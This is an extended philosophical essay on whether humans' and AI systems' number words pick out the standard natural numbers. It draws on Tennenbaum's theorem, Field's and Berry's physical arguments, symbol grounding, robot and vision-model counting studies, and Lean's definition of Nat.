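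This is a convincing point about what we need to *state* Horsten's account, but a less convincing one about the child, who can add 28 and 23 without knowing what a finite string is. Halbach and Horsten insist on this difference. Observers use the notion of finiteness to explain why the child's numbers are standard, but the child may not have that notion. An engineer can also build something that adds, whereas an appeal to intuition gives the engineer nothing to build.

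Horsten replies to Thoralf that his own question is a different one. He assumes that people refer to the standard numbers and asks how they came to do so. He points out that we can ask how people came to refer to molecules without first convincing someone who doubts that molecules exist. When a sceptic reinterprets the sentence "addition is computable", Horsten replies that our own language, with the meanings it already has, is "rock bottom".

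Part of this reply holds even without that assumption. Putnam's argument shows that a sceptic can reinterpret any *sentence* about computation, but a person who adds also carries out a method. If that method has to compute the addition of whatever model the person's words refer to, Tennenbaum's theorem excludes every non-standard model, whether or not the person has a word for "computable". The difficulty is to find facts about the person that make this requirement apply to every number.

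### A machine that adds

Suppose a system combines an ordinary program that adds numerals of any length, given enough memory, with a reasoner that accepts the axioms of PA. Tennenbaum's theorem applies only if the system has both. With only the adder, its numerals could refer to the pairs, and with only the reasoner, they could refer to the elements of any model of PA. If the adder has to compute addition on the same numbers that the axioms describe, those numbers must be standard.

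This result is attractive to an engineer because the machine doesn't need second-order logic, the omega-rule, a definition of "finite" or knowledge that its method works. It also needs less induction than PA provides. The method excludes the non-standard numbers through what it does, whereas a sceptic could reinterpret an added axiom.

The machine must actually use such a method, though. A network can get sums right in other ways, as GPT-J's clocks and Qwen3-32B's faulty working showed. A language model that sends its sums to Python has access to a general method. But the "+" in its sentences about induction would also have to mean the operation that Python carries out, and connecting the model to Python doesn't guarantee this.

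We also have to explain why the adder must work for everything the system calls a number. All the sums the adder ever computes fit a non-standard model too, as does the infinite table of sums. They would conflict with that model only if the adder also had to handle the model's extra elements, which no one can type in.

The builders might tell the system that every number has a numeral that the adder accepts. But as Halbach and Horsten point out, PA already proves a coded version of "every number has a numeral". This is true even in a non-standard model, because the non-standard numbers there have non-standard numerals. So the builders' sentence doesn't help unless "numeral" already means a string that the machine could process. Instead of adding an axiom, they could build the system so that it treats something as a number only if it is such a string, which is close to Halbach and Horsten's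 final proposal.

Finally, "could actually process" must cover strings that no existing machine can hold. A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold a number of at most about 38 billion digits. If we imagine a machine with enough memory and time for any numeral, we have to add that the numeral is finite, and Thoralf will ask what we mean by "finite". Proving that the adder always stops won't answer him, since what we prove also holds in non-standard models. Horsten relies on the world to make the method stop after finitely many steps. If he is right, the meaning of a machine's number words depends partly on how physical processes and time work.

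## Can physical objects and time fix what "finite" means?

Counting physical objects might help to fix what number words mean. A child who has often counted five pebbles connects "5" with heaps of that size, and a machine could get the same practice. But the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever count 10¹⁰⁰ of anything. Every heap that anyone could count therefore fits both the ordinary numbers and a list of number words that starts again after 10¹⁰⁰.

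With more pebbles we could exclude the circular list, but not the non-standard numbers, because those would have no heaps even if every ordinary number had one.

To fix all the numbers, we would need a row of objects or events (an ω-sequence) with a first member and no last one, in which every member is finitely many places from the start. We would also need something that makes the number words match this row, with one number for each member and none left over.

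Francis Davey asked on a mailing list in 2006 how he could know that the universe doesn't contain a non-standard number of hadrons (protons, neutrons and similar particles). Robert Black replied that people who doubt whether "finite" has a definite meaning can't wonder about this, because they won't understand "non-standard" either. Sazonov (2006), in *First-order arithmetical truth/the intended model of arithmetic*, answered that "standard" was the word he didn't understand. He had a clear idea of the feasible numbers, roughly those that people could actually reach. If a number is feasible, so is the next one, yet some numbers are too large to be feasible. In his view, every number sequence we can imagine begins with a part like this and is therefore non-standard.

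"Feasible" is vague in the way that "bald" is. Franzen (1998) points out in *Comments on a paper by Hartry Field* that the doubt about "finite" is different. There is no range of borderline cases between the clearly finite and the clearly infinite where we hesitate. People who think "finite" is indeterminate usually do so because of non-standard models.

### Field's assumptions about time

In the paper that Franzen was discussing, the philosopher Hartry Field looked for an ω-sequence in time. *Internalism and the Determinacy of Mathematics* (Picollo and Waxman, 2023) summarises his view that arithmetical words have a definite meaning because our reasoning links them to physical words and to certain hypotheses about the cosmos.

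Field considers sets of events that have an earliest and a latest member, and whose members all occur at least one second apart. We can call these sets "spaced". The ticks of a clock from noon to one o'clock are a spaced set with 3,601 members, if we include both ends. He makes two assumptions about time:

1. Time is endless, so there are spaced sets of every finite size.
2. No spaced set is infinite, so only finitely many seconds lie between any two events.

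He derives a test for "finitely many" from these. There are finitely many things of some kind exactly when we can pair each of them with a different member of some spaced set. By this test there are finitely many planets, because we can pair them with eight ticks of a clock, but not finitely many natural numbers, because every spaced set is too small.

The test needs both assumptions. If time lasted only 10²⁰ seconds, no spaced set could have more than 10²⁰ + 1 members, and a heap of 10²¹ grains of sand would count as infinite. If infinitely many seconds lay between two events, a spaced set could be infinite, and some infinite collections would count as finite.

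Suppose an interpreter gives a speaker's number words a non-standard meaning but leaves "event", "earlier" and "one second apart" alone. The speaker accepts the test and believes that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. Let *a* be a non-standard number. For the speaker's beliefs to be true, the numbers below *a* must pair with members of a spaced set. That set consists of real events, so by the second assumption it is finite. But infinitely many numbers lie below *a*, so the pairing is impossible, and the interpretation makes one of the speaker's beliefs false.

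### Does "finite" come in too early?

The second assumption contains the word "infinite". Franzen objects that even if "event" and "second" are perfectly definite, "finitely many events" is no more definite than "finitely many numbers". Someone who doubts that "finite" has one meaning will therefore doubt that the assumptions do.

Field (1998), in *Franzen on "which undecidables have determinate truth value"*, replied that he wasn't trying to convince such a person. He was writing for people who are strongly inclined to think "finite" is determinate but can't see how it could be. They can't see how because our practice fixes what we mean, but that practice seems to consist of the sentences we accept, and those sentences have non-standard models. Franzen (1998), in a post with the same title, found this helpful but puzzling. He asked how "finite" gets any determinacy from the physical words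 if we already accept it as determinate.

Field could reasonably reply, though the exchange doesn't include this reply, that his argument can explain the meaning of "finite" without proving to a doubter that the meaning exists. Horsten's account of addition was also meant to explain a meaning in this way. On Field's explanation, time itself excludes the non-standard numbers, and the speaker doesn't have to be able to define "finite" in other words. Franzen is right that this gives a doubter no reason to stop doubting.

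### If physics proves Field wrong

Field accepts that his assumptions could be false. In *Simpson query* (1998), he describes the view we might then have to hold, which he calls View W, for "weird". On this view, every arithmetical sentence that our fullest mathematical theory neither proves nor refutes is indeterminate. Such a sentence is still either true or false, just as a man with very little hair is either bald or not bald, but nothing determines which.

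Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is one of these sentences. Then every ordinary even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, because otherwise the theory could refute the conjecture by calculation. It seems to follow that the conjecture is true, but Field (1998), in another reply under the Franzen title, answers that if "natural number" is indeterminate, a statement about all numbers can hold for every genuine natural number without being determinately true.

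View W also implies that our fullest theory isn't determinately consistent. If the theory is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it can't prove its own consistency, which is therefore one of the undecided sentences. Field finds the view unattractive but coherent, and he sees a strong case that we have to accept it unless someone can explain what makes "finite" determinate.

His first assumption is false if the universe ends. An ω-sequence might instead fit inside a single second, with events at a half, three quarters, seven eighths and so on. That would require time to be infinitely divisible and events to occur at every scale, and physics could refute those assumptions too.

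Berry, in *Physical Possibility and Determinate Number Theory*, adds objections that would remain even if Field were right about time. Field's account covers only people who believe that time has this structure, but someone with no opinion about cosmology can surely talk about numbers. It also isn't clear why an interpreter must treat a belief about time as true, since people sometimes have false beliefs and few would say that the structure of time is part of what "number" means. Finally, if time had a non-standard structure that nobody could detect, people would have the same experiences and do the same arithmetic, but on Field's account their number words would refer to a non-standard model.

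### Berry's coin flips

Berry proposes relying on what physics allows rather than on how long time actually lasts. She imagines a game in which a perverse interpreter tries to give a speaker's number words a non-standard meaning, and a realist tries to show what is wrong with each attempt. Both may use ordinary mathematics to describe the interpretations, since Putnam used it to construct his. The interpreter must choose one model of the numbers for all physically possible situations and keep the basic axioms about successor, addition and multiplication true. The argument has four further premises.

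1. **Physical words.** "Coin flip", "landed heads", "before" and "physically possible" have their ordinary meanings.
2. **Counting rules.** Flip 0 is the flip that comes before all the others. If x is flip n, then flip n + 1 is the next flip after x. Only coin flips have places in this count, and no flip has two numbers. These rules hold in every physically possible situation.
3. **Induction for flips.** Suppose flip 0 landed heads and, whenever there is a flip n that landed heads, there is also a flip n + 1 that landed heads. Then for every number n, there is a flip n that landed heads. This too holds in every physically possible situation.
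4. **Endless flips.** It is physically possible for there to be a series of independent random events, each with two outcomes, that has a first member and a next member after each one.

The second and third premises don't require anyone to flip coins forever. If there are only ten flips and all of them land heads, the condition in the third premise fails at the tenth flip, so induction doesn't lead to a false prediction. Berry thinks such principles are as central to our understanding of numbers as Peano's axioms, so any interpretation that makes them false is a misinterpretation of the speaker.

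As an example of the fourth premise, Berry suggests measuring an electron's spin repeatedly. The series of measurements may be an ω-sequence or continue beyond one, with later measurements that have infinitely many before them.

The argument then runs as follows.

1. Take a possible endless series of flips. However long it is, it begins with an ω-sequence, which we can call the early flips.
2. Since the flips are random and independent, any combination of outcomes is possible. In one possible situation, all the early flips land heads and any later ones land tails.
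3. Suppose the speaker's numbers include non-standard ones. By the counting rules, 0 goes with the first flip, 1 with the next, and so on. The ordinary numbers therefore use up all the early flips, and with them all the heads.
4. So "there is a flip n and it landed heads" is true of 0, and whenever it is true of a number, it is true of the next. But it is false of every non-standard number, which goes with tails or with no flip at all.
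5. Induction for flips is therefore false in this situation, which contradicts the third premise. The speaker's numbers can't include non-standard ones.

Open-ended induction excludes the extra elements only if some word or phrase applies to exactly the standard numbers. In Berry's argument, "landed heads" does so in one possible situation. The speaker doesn't have to describe that situation, know which flips are the early ones, or have any opinion about how long time lasts.

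Step 2 relies on Berry's claim that every combination could occur, which is an assumption about what random processes can do. With fair coins, the chance that every flip in an infinite series lands heads is zero. That doesn't make it impossible, since every particular infinite series of results has probability zero and one must occur if the flips go on forever. But the probabilities don't show that it is possible either. Berry notes that readers can avoid the question by assuming directly that physics allows an ω-sequence of events that some physical description picks out.

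### A universe that ends

Berry's argument still works if we discover that our own universe will end, provided the laws of physics allow another history in which it doesn't. But if the laws implied that every possible universe is finite, the argument's fourth premise would be false.

Berry then falls back on metaphysical possibility, which covers what could have happened even under different laws. It is hard to deny that an endless series of coin flips is possible in this wider sense, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. But the speaker's word "possible" must now cover possibilities that physics doesn't describe, so this version is less help to someone who hoped that contact with the physical world would fix the meaning of "finite".

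A third version relies only on what it would be reasonable to rule out in advance. People are confident, without investigating any coins, that induction holds for coin flips. This confidence is reasonable if their numbers are standard, but with non-standard numbers they would be dismissing a possible series of flips for no good reason. Berry suggests that a charitable interpreter should avoid making people out to be so dogmatic. This version doesn't need a definite notion of possibility, but it does need such charity to help determine meaning, and an engineer might reasonably ask why that charity should extend to a machine.

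### Reinterpreting "possible"

Berry acknowledges that her argument doesn't stop an interpreter who may reinterpret every word at once, which was Putnam's strategy. Putnam argued that even statements about what would have happened have unintended interpretations that fit everything anyone will ever observe. If "physically possible" is interpreted so that it leaves out the situation in which exactly the early flips land heads, Berry's argument no longer rules out non-standard numbers. Henkin's models leave out the collection of standard numbers in much the same way.

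So Berry's conclusion is conditional. Many philosophers think that contact with cats and electrons fixes what the words for them mean, but that nothing similar fixes what number words mean. If they accept that "physically possible" has a definite meaning, and her other premises hold, they can't use Putnam's argument to deny that number words have one. They could still deny that either has a definite meaning, or doubt that number words do for some other reason.

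The weakest step seems to be the one from "coin" to "possible". Coins cause people to talk about coins, but flips that never happen don't cause anything, so the causal reply to Putnam gives less support to "possible", the word Berry needs most. Clarke-Doane (2025) also argues, in *Logical Dependence of Physical Determinism on Set-theoretic Metatheory*, that even whether a physical theory fixes a unique future can depend on which disputed axioms of set theory we choose. If so, we can't assume that questions about physical possibility are more definite than questions about mathematics.

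Berry's argument can tolerate some indefiniteness, because it needs only one suitable situation to count as possible on every acceptable reading of "possible". Clarke-Doane's argument concerns determinism and doesn't show that coin flips are affected. Berry also doubts that people's grasp of the numbers comes from their beliefs about possibility, and suspects there must be another explanation.

Engineers could program a machine to accept the counting rules and induction for coin flips. They would still have to explain how its words came to refer to coins and possibilities, which depends partly on its sensors and training.

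### Should an AI expect only standard moments?

One speaker in Yudkowsky's *Second-Order Logic* wonders what logic an AI should use, given that it will act in the physical universe. The machine that searches for a contradiction in PA stops in some non-standard models, but the speaker expects never to see it stop, because people only experience standard moments of time. Each of these moments is finitely far from the start, though there is no last one. The speaker thinks only second-order logic can express this.

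The other speaker replies that first-order set theory can prove PA consistent. An AI that used set theory to describe time would therefore also expect the machine to run forever.

But the same difficulty arises for set theory. If set theory is consistent, some of its models contain a "proof" that it isn't. We could build a second machine to search for such a proof. The first speaker doesn't expect this machine to stop either, and asks whether the other speaker would need a still stronger theory to predict that. The first speaker argues that someone who keeps moving to stronger theories to get the right prediction already assumes that all moments are standard.

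Perhaps the universe will run out of usable energy, so no machine could compute forever. The problem would then disappear, because first-order axioms can describe a fixed, finite stretch of time. The first speaker answers that nobody knows for certain that the energy will run out, and wouldn't want to build an AI that assumed it. When the other suggests that perhaps only finite universes can exist, the first points out that they are disputing what "finite" means.

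The first speaker also appeals to simplicity, arguing that a single rule about all properties would explain why time obeys every one of PA's infinitely many induction axioms. Without such a rule, this would be a remarkable coincidence. The other speaker replies that an AI could learn in a way that handles infinite lists of axioms directly. This seems right about learning, because a short program can generate the whole list.

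### Can anyone observe "never"?

A reader of the dialogue expected someone to object that "this machine never halts" isn't a prediction, since nobody can watch the machine forever. Another reader replied that the claim combines infinitely many testable predictions, that the machine doesn't halt after one step, that it doesn't halt after two, and so on. Someone else compared the claim to saying that nobody will ever send information faster than light. One reader thought "this machine halts" was more troublesome, because it leaves open when to look.

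If the machine never halts, PA can prove each of those separate predictions, so an AI that accepted only PA would never have to explain away a failed prediction about an ordinary step. But before doing the calculations, it would have no general expectation that they will all give the same result.

Suppose we could watch a computer finish infinitely many steps in two minutes, taking one minute over the first step, half a minute over the second, a quarter of a minute over the third, and so on. Philosophers call this a supertask. Warren and Waxman (2019), in *Supertasks and arithmetical truth*, grant for the sake of argument that such a computer is physically possible, and cite work suggesting that certain curved spacetimes would allow one. They imagine it checking Goldbach's conjecture one even number at a time.

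If the computer finds no counterexample, we learn that the conjecture holds for each standard even number above 2, but PA can already prove each of these cases. To conclude that the conjecture holds for *all* numbers, we need the omega-rule or a strong form of induction, and Warren and Waxman argue that the computer doesn't explain why either is valid. In effect, the computer has produced the infinite table from the discussion of Kripke, which also fits non-standard models.

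They recognise that we could also use the computer's completed steps, which would form an infinite physical structure, to settle what "all numbers" means. But this approach is closely related to Field's proposal, and it no longer depends on the structure computing anything.

### "Still working on that part"

Near the end of the dialogue, the second speaker asks how anyone would make an AI reason as the first speaker wants. The first replies, "Er… I'm still working on that part." The second wouldn't be surprised if any formal version of that reasoning looked exactly like believing that one lives inside a model of first-order set theory, and the first wouldn't be too surprised either.

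We can partly check this by trying to write such a version. The first speaker describes the AI as trusting that any theory it believes consistent will never yield a contradiction at any real moment. Engineers could program a rule that whenever the AI accepts a theory, it also accepts that a machine searching that theory for contradictions never halts. The AI would then make all the predictions in the dialogue, including the one about set theory. But a program could list everything the AI would ever accept in this way. If the list is consistent, it is another first-order theory with non-standard models. So the second speaker is right about the AI's reasoning, at least for this version.

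The first speaker can reply that every moment may be finitely far from the start, even if no human or superintelligence can properly express that idea. Field made the same assumption, but he used the structure of time to explain what "finite" means, whereas the AI in the dialogue would already have to understand "standard" in order to expect only standard moments. Time could help give the AI that understanding only if its words for events and seconds already referred to real events and seconds.

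## How could an AI system's number words be tied to numbers?

The arguments about time and coin flips all depended on words that already referred to something, such as "second" or "coin". To apply those arguments to an AI system, we would first have to explain how any of its words come to refer to anything.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would look up each sign, find more signs they couldn't read, and never learn what any of them stood for. Harnad thought that a computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. People can interpret its output, but he calls that interpretation "parasitic" on what the symbols mean to us (quoted in Nunes and Antunes, *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). He proposed connecting some of the symbols to what the machine's sensors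 detect.

Numbers are unusual because they don't look or sound like anything. A dictionary couldn't teach you what a dog looks like, but you could work out much of what unfamiliar numerals mean from a long list of sums. For example, the numeral that never changes what you add it to must be zero.

### Meaning from the roles of words

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning consists of its relations to other words and ideas. For example, a postage stamp could be made of clear glass or exist only online. It would still be a stamp, roughly because you pay for it and use it to have a letter delivered, and a system can learn those relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference to things in the world as one optional part of a concept's role.

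Piantadosi and Hill are replying to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to answer English messages convincingly, but it couldn't recognize a coconut. They accept that the octopus is missing part of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like, but numbers have no appearance.

They also describe how a system can acquire a role that nobody built into it, through Church encoding, named after the logician Alonzo Church. In the usual version for numbers, 3 is the instruction to do something three times. Given an operation f and a starting point x, it returns f(f(f(x))). To add 2 to 3, we apply f three times and then twice more. These instructions combine as numbers do, even though they don't resemble heaps of pebbles, and a network's internal states might combine in the same way.

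A common objection to such accounts is that we can trivially find some mapping between a system's states and things in the world, so a mapping alone doesn't make the states about those things (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). This is a serious problem for "cat", which must refer to cats and not, say, cherries. It matters less for number words, because any structure isomorphic to the natural numbers will do. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may be just their role.

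If the role of "plus" includes the rule x + Sy = S(x + y), a system that applied the rule to every number couldn't mean quus by "plus". In a network that drops carries in long sums, "plus" doesn't have that role, though the network's answers to short sums may suggest that it does. So this kind of account explains what would rule out a finite deviation, but the network still has to acquire the role.

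Non-standard numbers are harder to exclude. If the role of "number" consists of the sentences a system accepts and the inferences it makes, a non-standard model of true arithmetic also fits that role. "Do it *a* times" makes sense inside such a model even when *a* is non-standard.

### What true statements can teach

Bender and Koller also doubted that a system could learn what programs do from source code alone. Others replied that programmers write tests such as `assert 2 + 2 == 4`, which show that two expressions have the same value. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could learn from this kind of evidence.

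Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. After finitely many questions, it must assign a code to each expression it receives. It succeeds if a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can always tell from two codes and a context whether the expressions have the same value there.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, a very short program succeeds. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the given expression, and stops at the first match. For 2 + 6, the first match might be "8", and the code is the position of "8" in the list. Every other sum that comes to 8 gets the same code.

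This works for sums of any length, but the program hasn't learned to add, since it must query the oracle for each new sum. If the oracle used "+" for quus, the same program would compute quus equally well. The oracle is in effect an infinite table of sums, which rules out every finite deviation from addition but doesn't rule out non-standard numbers.

In real code, however, the same expression can have different values in different places. In Python, for example, `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`. Merrill and colleagues prove that every learner can fail on expressions of this kind. Their programs test whether a number n is less than M, where M is either a fixed number not given to the learner or infinity. If M is infinity, every test the learner queries is true, and it has to stop querying at some point. If the largest n it queried was 1,000, it would have received the same answers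 with M = 1,001. It therefore produces the same codes in both cases, although the tests have different values for every n from 1,001 on.

A learner in Gold's model could handle this by guessing that M is infinity until a test comes out false, but Merrill and colleagues' learner can't revise its codes later. They add that the task becomes easy if n has an upper limit, because the learner can keep halving the range in which M might lie. For n up to a million, 20 questions are enough.

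They present the theorem as a limit on systems that learn from text without grounding. I don't think grounding would help with this task, because the obstacle is the finite number of tests. A robot that could test the rule on real heaps of n pebbles, one heap at a time, would also have to stop somewhere, and M could be one more than the size of its largest heap.

### A robot that counts to ten

Engineers have tried versions of Harnad's remedy with numbers for some years. In *A robot that counts like a child*, Pecyna, Cangelosi and Di Nuovo (2020) first trained a network for the humanoid robot iCub to point and to recite the numbers from 1 to 10, then to count real objects while pointing at them.

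Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026), in *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, used a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm visited up to ten objects in turn. At each step, a network received the camera image and signals from the arm's joints. It had to give the count so far and predict the arm's next movement. The researchers compared this network with networks that received only the images.

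With a tenth of the training data, the network with the arm's signals counted correctly 96.8 per cent of the time, and a vision-only network 60.6 per cent. Both had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. That earlier training hurt the vision-only networks, the best of which scored 77.9 per cent without it. With all the data, the network with the arm's signals scored 100 per cent and the vision-only network 97.6 per cent.

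The researchers then shuffled the joint signals so that they no longer matched the images. The score barely changed, at 96.6 per cent, so the network's advantage didn't come from information about where the arm was pointing. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that having a body gives the learning process a helpful structure. The network with the arm may also have done better because it was recurrent and went through the images one by one, whereas the vision-only network that saw the whole sequence averaged them.

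The network with the arm learned "one" first, then "two", then "three", much as children do. While it counted, its internal state moved around a circle by about 30.6 degrees at each step, so it would be back near its starting point after 12 steps. A circle is enough for its task, but nobody tested it beyond ten, so we can't tell whether it would have confused 12 with 0.

This kind of training connects "five" with groups of five objects, which text alone doesn't do. It gives ten number words a use but leaves open how the list continues, so it doesn't rule out finite deviations above ten or non-standard numbers.

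### Counting what a picture shows

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, have seen far more objects than any robot arm. But *CountVideoBench* (2026) traces their weakness at counting to their training on pictures with captions, which contain almost no information about how many things there are. Reports differ on how serious the weakness is. *CountVideoBench* cites an earlier test in which models counted reliably when a picture contained only one type of shape. *Counting Circuits* (2026) tested three models on counting one to ten black dots, coloured polygons or realistic objects, and found that all three did much worse than people, even on the dots.

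Children often point as they count, and *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) tested whether pointing also helps models count. The researchers asked two models to count the objects in a picture, either directly or after listing or marking the objects' positions. Only exact answers counted as correct.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 25.2 per cent right when it answered directly. Listing the positions without seeing any marks raised this to 41.3 per cent, and the best versions with visible marks reached 45.5 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from dealing with the objects one at a time. Qwen3-VL-32B hardly improved, from 32.2 to at most 35.7 per cent, and in that best case its average error rose from 6.1 objects to 23.3. It often marked the same object twice or marked places where there was no object. Pointing helps only if each object gets exactly one mark, which is most of what counting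 is. (Stronger models were available by then, so these scores aren't the limit of what such systems can do.)

A model may answer correctly without counting. *SITUATE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Vo and colleagues in which models were right only 17 per cent of the time on pictures of things with an unusual number of parts, such as a hen with three legs. A model that says this hen has two legs is probably repeating what it has learned about hens. To find out whether a model's number words depend on what is in the picture, we need pictures in which the usual answer is wrong.

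### What an internal state was selected for

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that giving a system cameras and arms solves Harnad's problem. Connecting a word to an image in the same system only connects one internal state to another, and we still have to explain what makes the image about anything. The published version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying this information.

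The second condition allows for error. Some brain cells detect edges, and evolution kept them because they did. If such a cell responds when there is no edge, its response is an error. Smoke without fire isn't an error, because nothing selected smoke to indicate fire.

Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who deal with the world write the text they are trained on. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, a later stage of training that rewards, among other things, true answers. States that help a model give true answers survive this training because of the information they carry. A robot body isn't required, and having one doesn't help if the model's training ignores whether the robot's actions succeed. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters here,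 but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

The first condition is hard to apply to numbers, because numbers don't cause anything. A state can carry information about heaps of five, but not about heaps of 10¹⁰⁰, because there are none. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can come to represent the board, because doing so helps it predict the next move. A model trained on sums might come to represent numbers for a similar reason.

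Selection during training helps with Kripke's problem about mistakes. If a network's internal states survived training because they helped it add, we can call it a mistake when the network fails to carry a digit. We couldn't justify that from the network's dispositions alone.

However, the training included only finitely many sums. A state that helped the network add them also helped it follow a rule that differs from addition just beyond the longest of those sums, and the training history doesn't show which of these the state was selected for. Appealing to the program that marked the answers doesn't fully settle this. Engineers can inspect that program, and it would have rewarded correct longer sums too, but it is another adding machine, so the question about plus and quus arises again for numbers too large for it to handle.

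If a network can't represent non-standard numbers because they were absent from its training, then it also can't represent any standard number larger than those in its training sums, which was also absent. If the network's words somehow extend to these larger standard numbers, we need to know why they don't also extend to non-standard ones.

In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that what a network represents may not match human concepts. GPT-J's clocks may be an example. They represent a number by its remainders and its approximate size, and no human concept of number is quite like that.

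### Meaning what people mean

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others, some of whom work with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think a language model's words can be connected to things in the same way. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) similarly holds that if a language model's words refer at all, it is because people's dealings with the world shaped the language it learned.

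If an AI system defers to people, as philosophers put it, its word "number" means whatever theirs does. Deference could deal with both failures at once. Lucie-7B got nearly all its 33-digit sums wrong, but if it deferred to people, those were mistakes about addition, just as someone with false beliefs about uranium is wrong about uranium. And if people's number words exclude non-standard numbers, the system's do too, without any special axioms or training. The next section covers whether people's words do exclude them.

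Harnad might object that this meaning is still parasitic. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a word that got its meaning from other people is different from a word that has no meaning until someone interprets it. Most people depend on others for what they mean by "uranium", and we don't conclude that they mean nothing by it.

Deferring to other people about a word takes more than repeating it. A tape recorder that plays "two plus two is four" doesn't defer to anyone. People who defer are usually ready to give up their own use of a word when someone who knows better corrects them. We can test an AI system for this by giving it both true and false corrections. If it accepts "68 + 57 = 5" as readily as "68 + 57 = 125", it is following whoever spoke last rather than deferring to people who know better.

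Deference also covers only what a system takes from people. Nobody taught GPT-J its clocks, and no community of speakers uses them, so they can't get a meaning from how people use them. The same would be true of a notation that a system invented for its own calculations. If its plans depended on that notation and not on the English word "number", what English speakers mean wouldn't settle what the plans were about.

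### Running code and checking proofs

Letting a system send its sums to Python removes most finite deviations in practice, and, through Tennenbaum's theorem, it is also the most promising way to exclude non-standard numbers. But it is unclear whether the language model or the whole loop of model and tools would be representing the numbers, a question Coelho Mollo and Millière raise about such cases in general. If it is the whole loop, "+" could mean what Python computes. If it is the model alone, Python is more like a reference book.

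Lean is a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. An AI system can write a proof in it, and a fairly small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows Lean's rules. Lean defines the natural numbers like this:

```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ (n : Nat) : Nat
```

The first line introduces a new type, or kind of object, called Nat. The other two give the ways to make one. Zero is a Nat, and if n is a Nat, so is its successor, succ n. Lean generates a rule called a recursor from this definition. If we supply a value for zero and a method for getting from the value for n to the value for succ n, the recursor gives us a value for every Nat.

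Lean defines addition in this way, with the same two rules as PA. If we supply proofs instead of values, the recursor becomes the principle of induction. Lean can also use the recursor to prove Peano's axioms about successor, so we don't have to add them separately.

Lean's kernel rejects false sums, and it also rejects working like Qwen3-32B's, in which wrong steps came before a right answer. A system that uses Lean can also prove statements about sums of every length, but it has to translate the question into Lean correctly. Subtraction on Nat, Lean's type of natural numbers, stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is provable. A system that took Lean's "−" for ordinary subtraction would have a valid proof of the wrong claim.

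The word "inductive" is meant to convey that zero and succ produce every Nat. Lean's rules express this as the principle of induction, which applies to every property of Nats. This is like second-order induction, and Lean can prove Dedekind's theorem that any two structures satisfying it are isomorphic. But the kernel checks only whether each step follows the rules, not whether "every property" covers all the properties there are. An interpretation like Henkin's, in which some properties are missing, therefore fits everything the kernel accepts.

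If Lean is consistent, the kernel will also never accept a proof of a contradiction from the axioms about c, the name from the compactness proof. Such a proof would use only finitely many of those axioms, so we could replace c with a large enough ordinary number and get a contradiction in Lean itself.

Lean can also run programs, and a program that returns a Nat returns an ordinary numeral. This gives Lean the same advantage as Python, but checking a proof about all Nats doesn't involve running a program on each of them. Lean's designers and users take Nat to contain only the standard numbers, and a system that defers to them can mean the same by it. Their use of "Nat" then excludes the non-standard numbers, and the kernel's approval of a proof does nothing further to exclude them.

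## Do people themselves intend a single structure?

If an AI system defers to people about what "number" means, its meaning is only as definite as theirs. Most mathematicians assume that people mean exactly the standard natural numbers, but some philosophers and logicians doubt this. People's use of number words might leave some sentences of arithmetic neither definitely true nor definitely false. Or it might settle every sentence but still leave open which structure people mean, since true arithmetic has non-standard models.

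### Warren and Waxman's challenge

The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Some people conclude that the hypothesis has no definite truth value. Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, point out that the same argument could be made about any sentence that PA leaves undecided, yet hardly anyone makes it. Both arguments assume that a sentence is true only if some favoured list of axioms proves it.

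Warren and Waxman ask instead what could explain why every sentence has a definite truth value. They think it can't just be a brute fact, any more than it is a brute fact that "cat" means cat. Their argument covers all of mathematics, but they note that it also works for arithmetic alone:

1. If arithmetic is determinate, either the world or people's practice makes it so.
2. If abstract objects play no essential part in explaining what words mean, the world doesn't make arithmetic determinate.
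3. If people have no powers that go beyond computation, their practice doesn't make it determinate either.
4. Abstract objects play no essential part in explaining what words mean.
5. People have no powers that go beyond computation.
6. So arithmetic is not determinate.

To support the fourth premise, Warren and Waxman consider a one-kilogram laptop that presses on a desk with a force of 9.81 newtons. We use the numbers 1 and 9.81 to describe what happens, but the numbers don't push the laptop down, and in other units we would use different ones. Warren and Waxman deny only that numbers help to explain physical events, including how people come to mean things, not that numbers exist.

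The fifth premise rests on the view that brains think by natural processes. If so, a program could simulate the behavior of even an ideal person who never made mistakes and had unlimited time and memory. It could then list every arithmetical sentence that this person would ever accept. By Gödel's theorem, if the list is consistent, it leaves some sentences undecided, and this is the case for the third premise.

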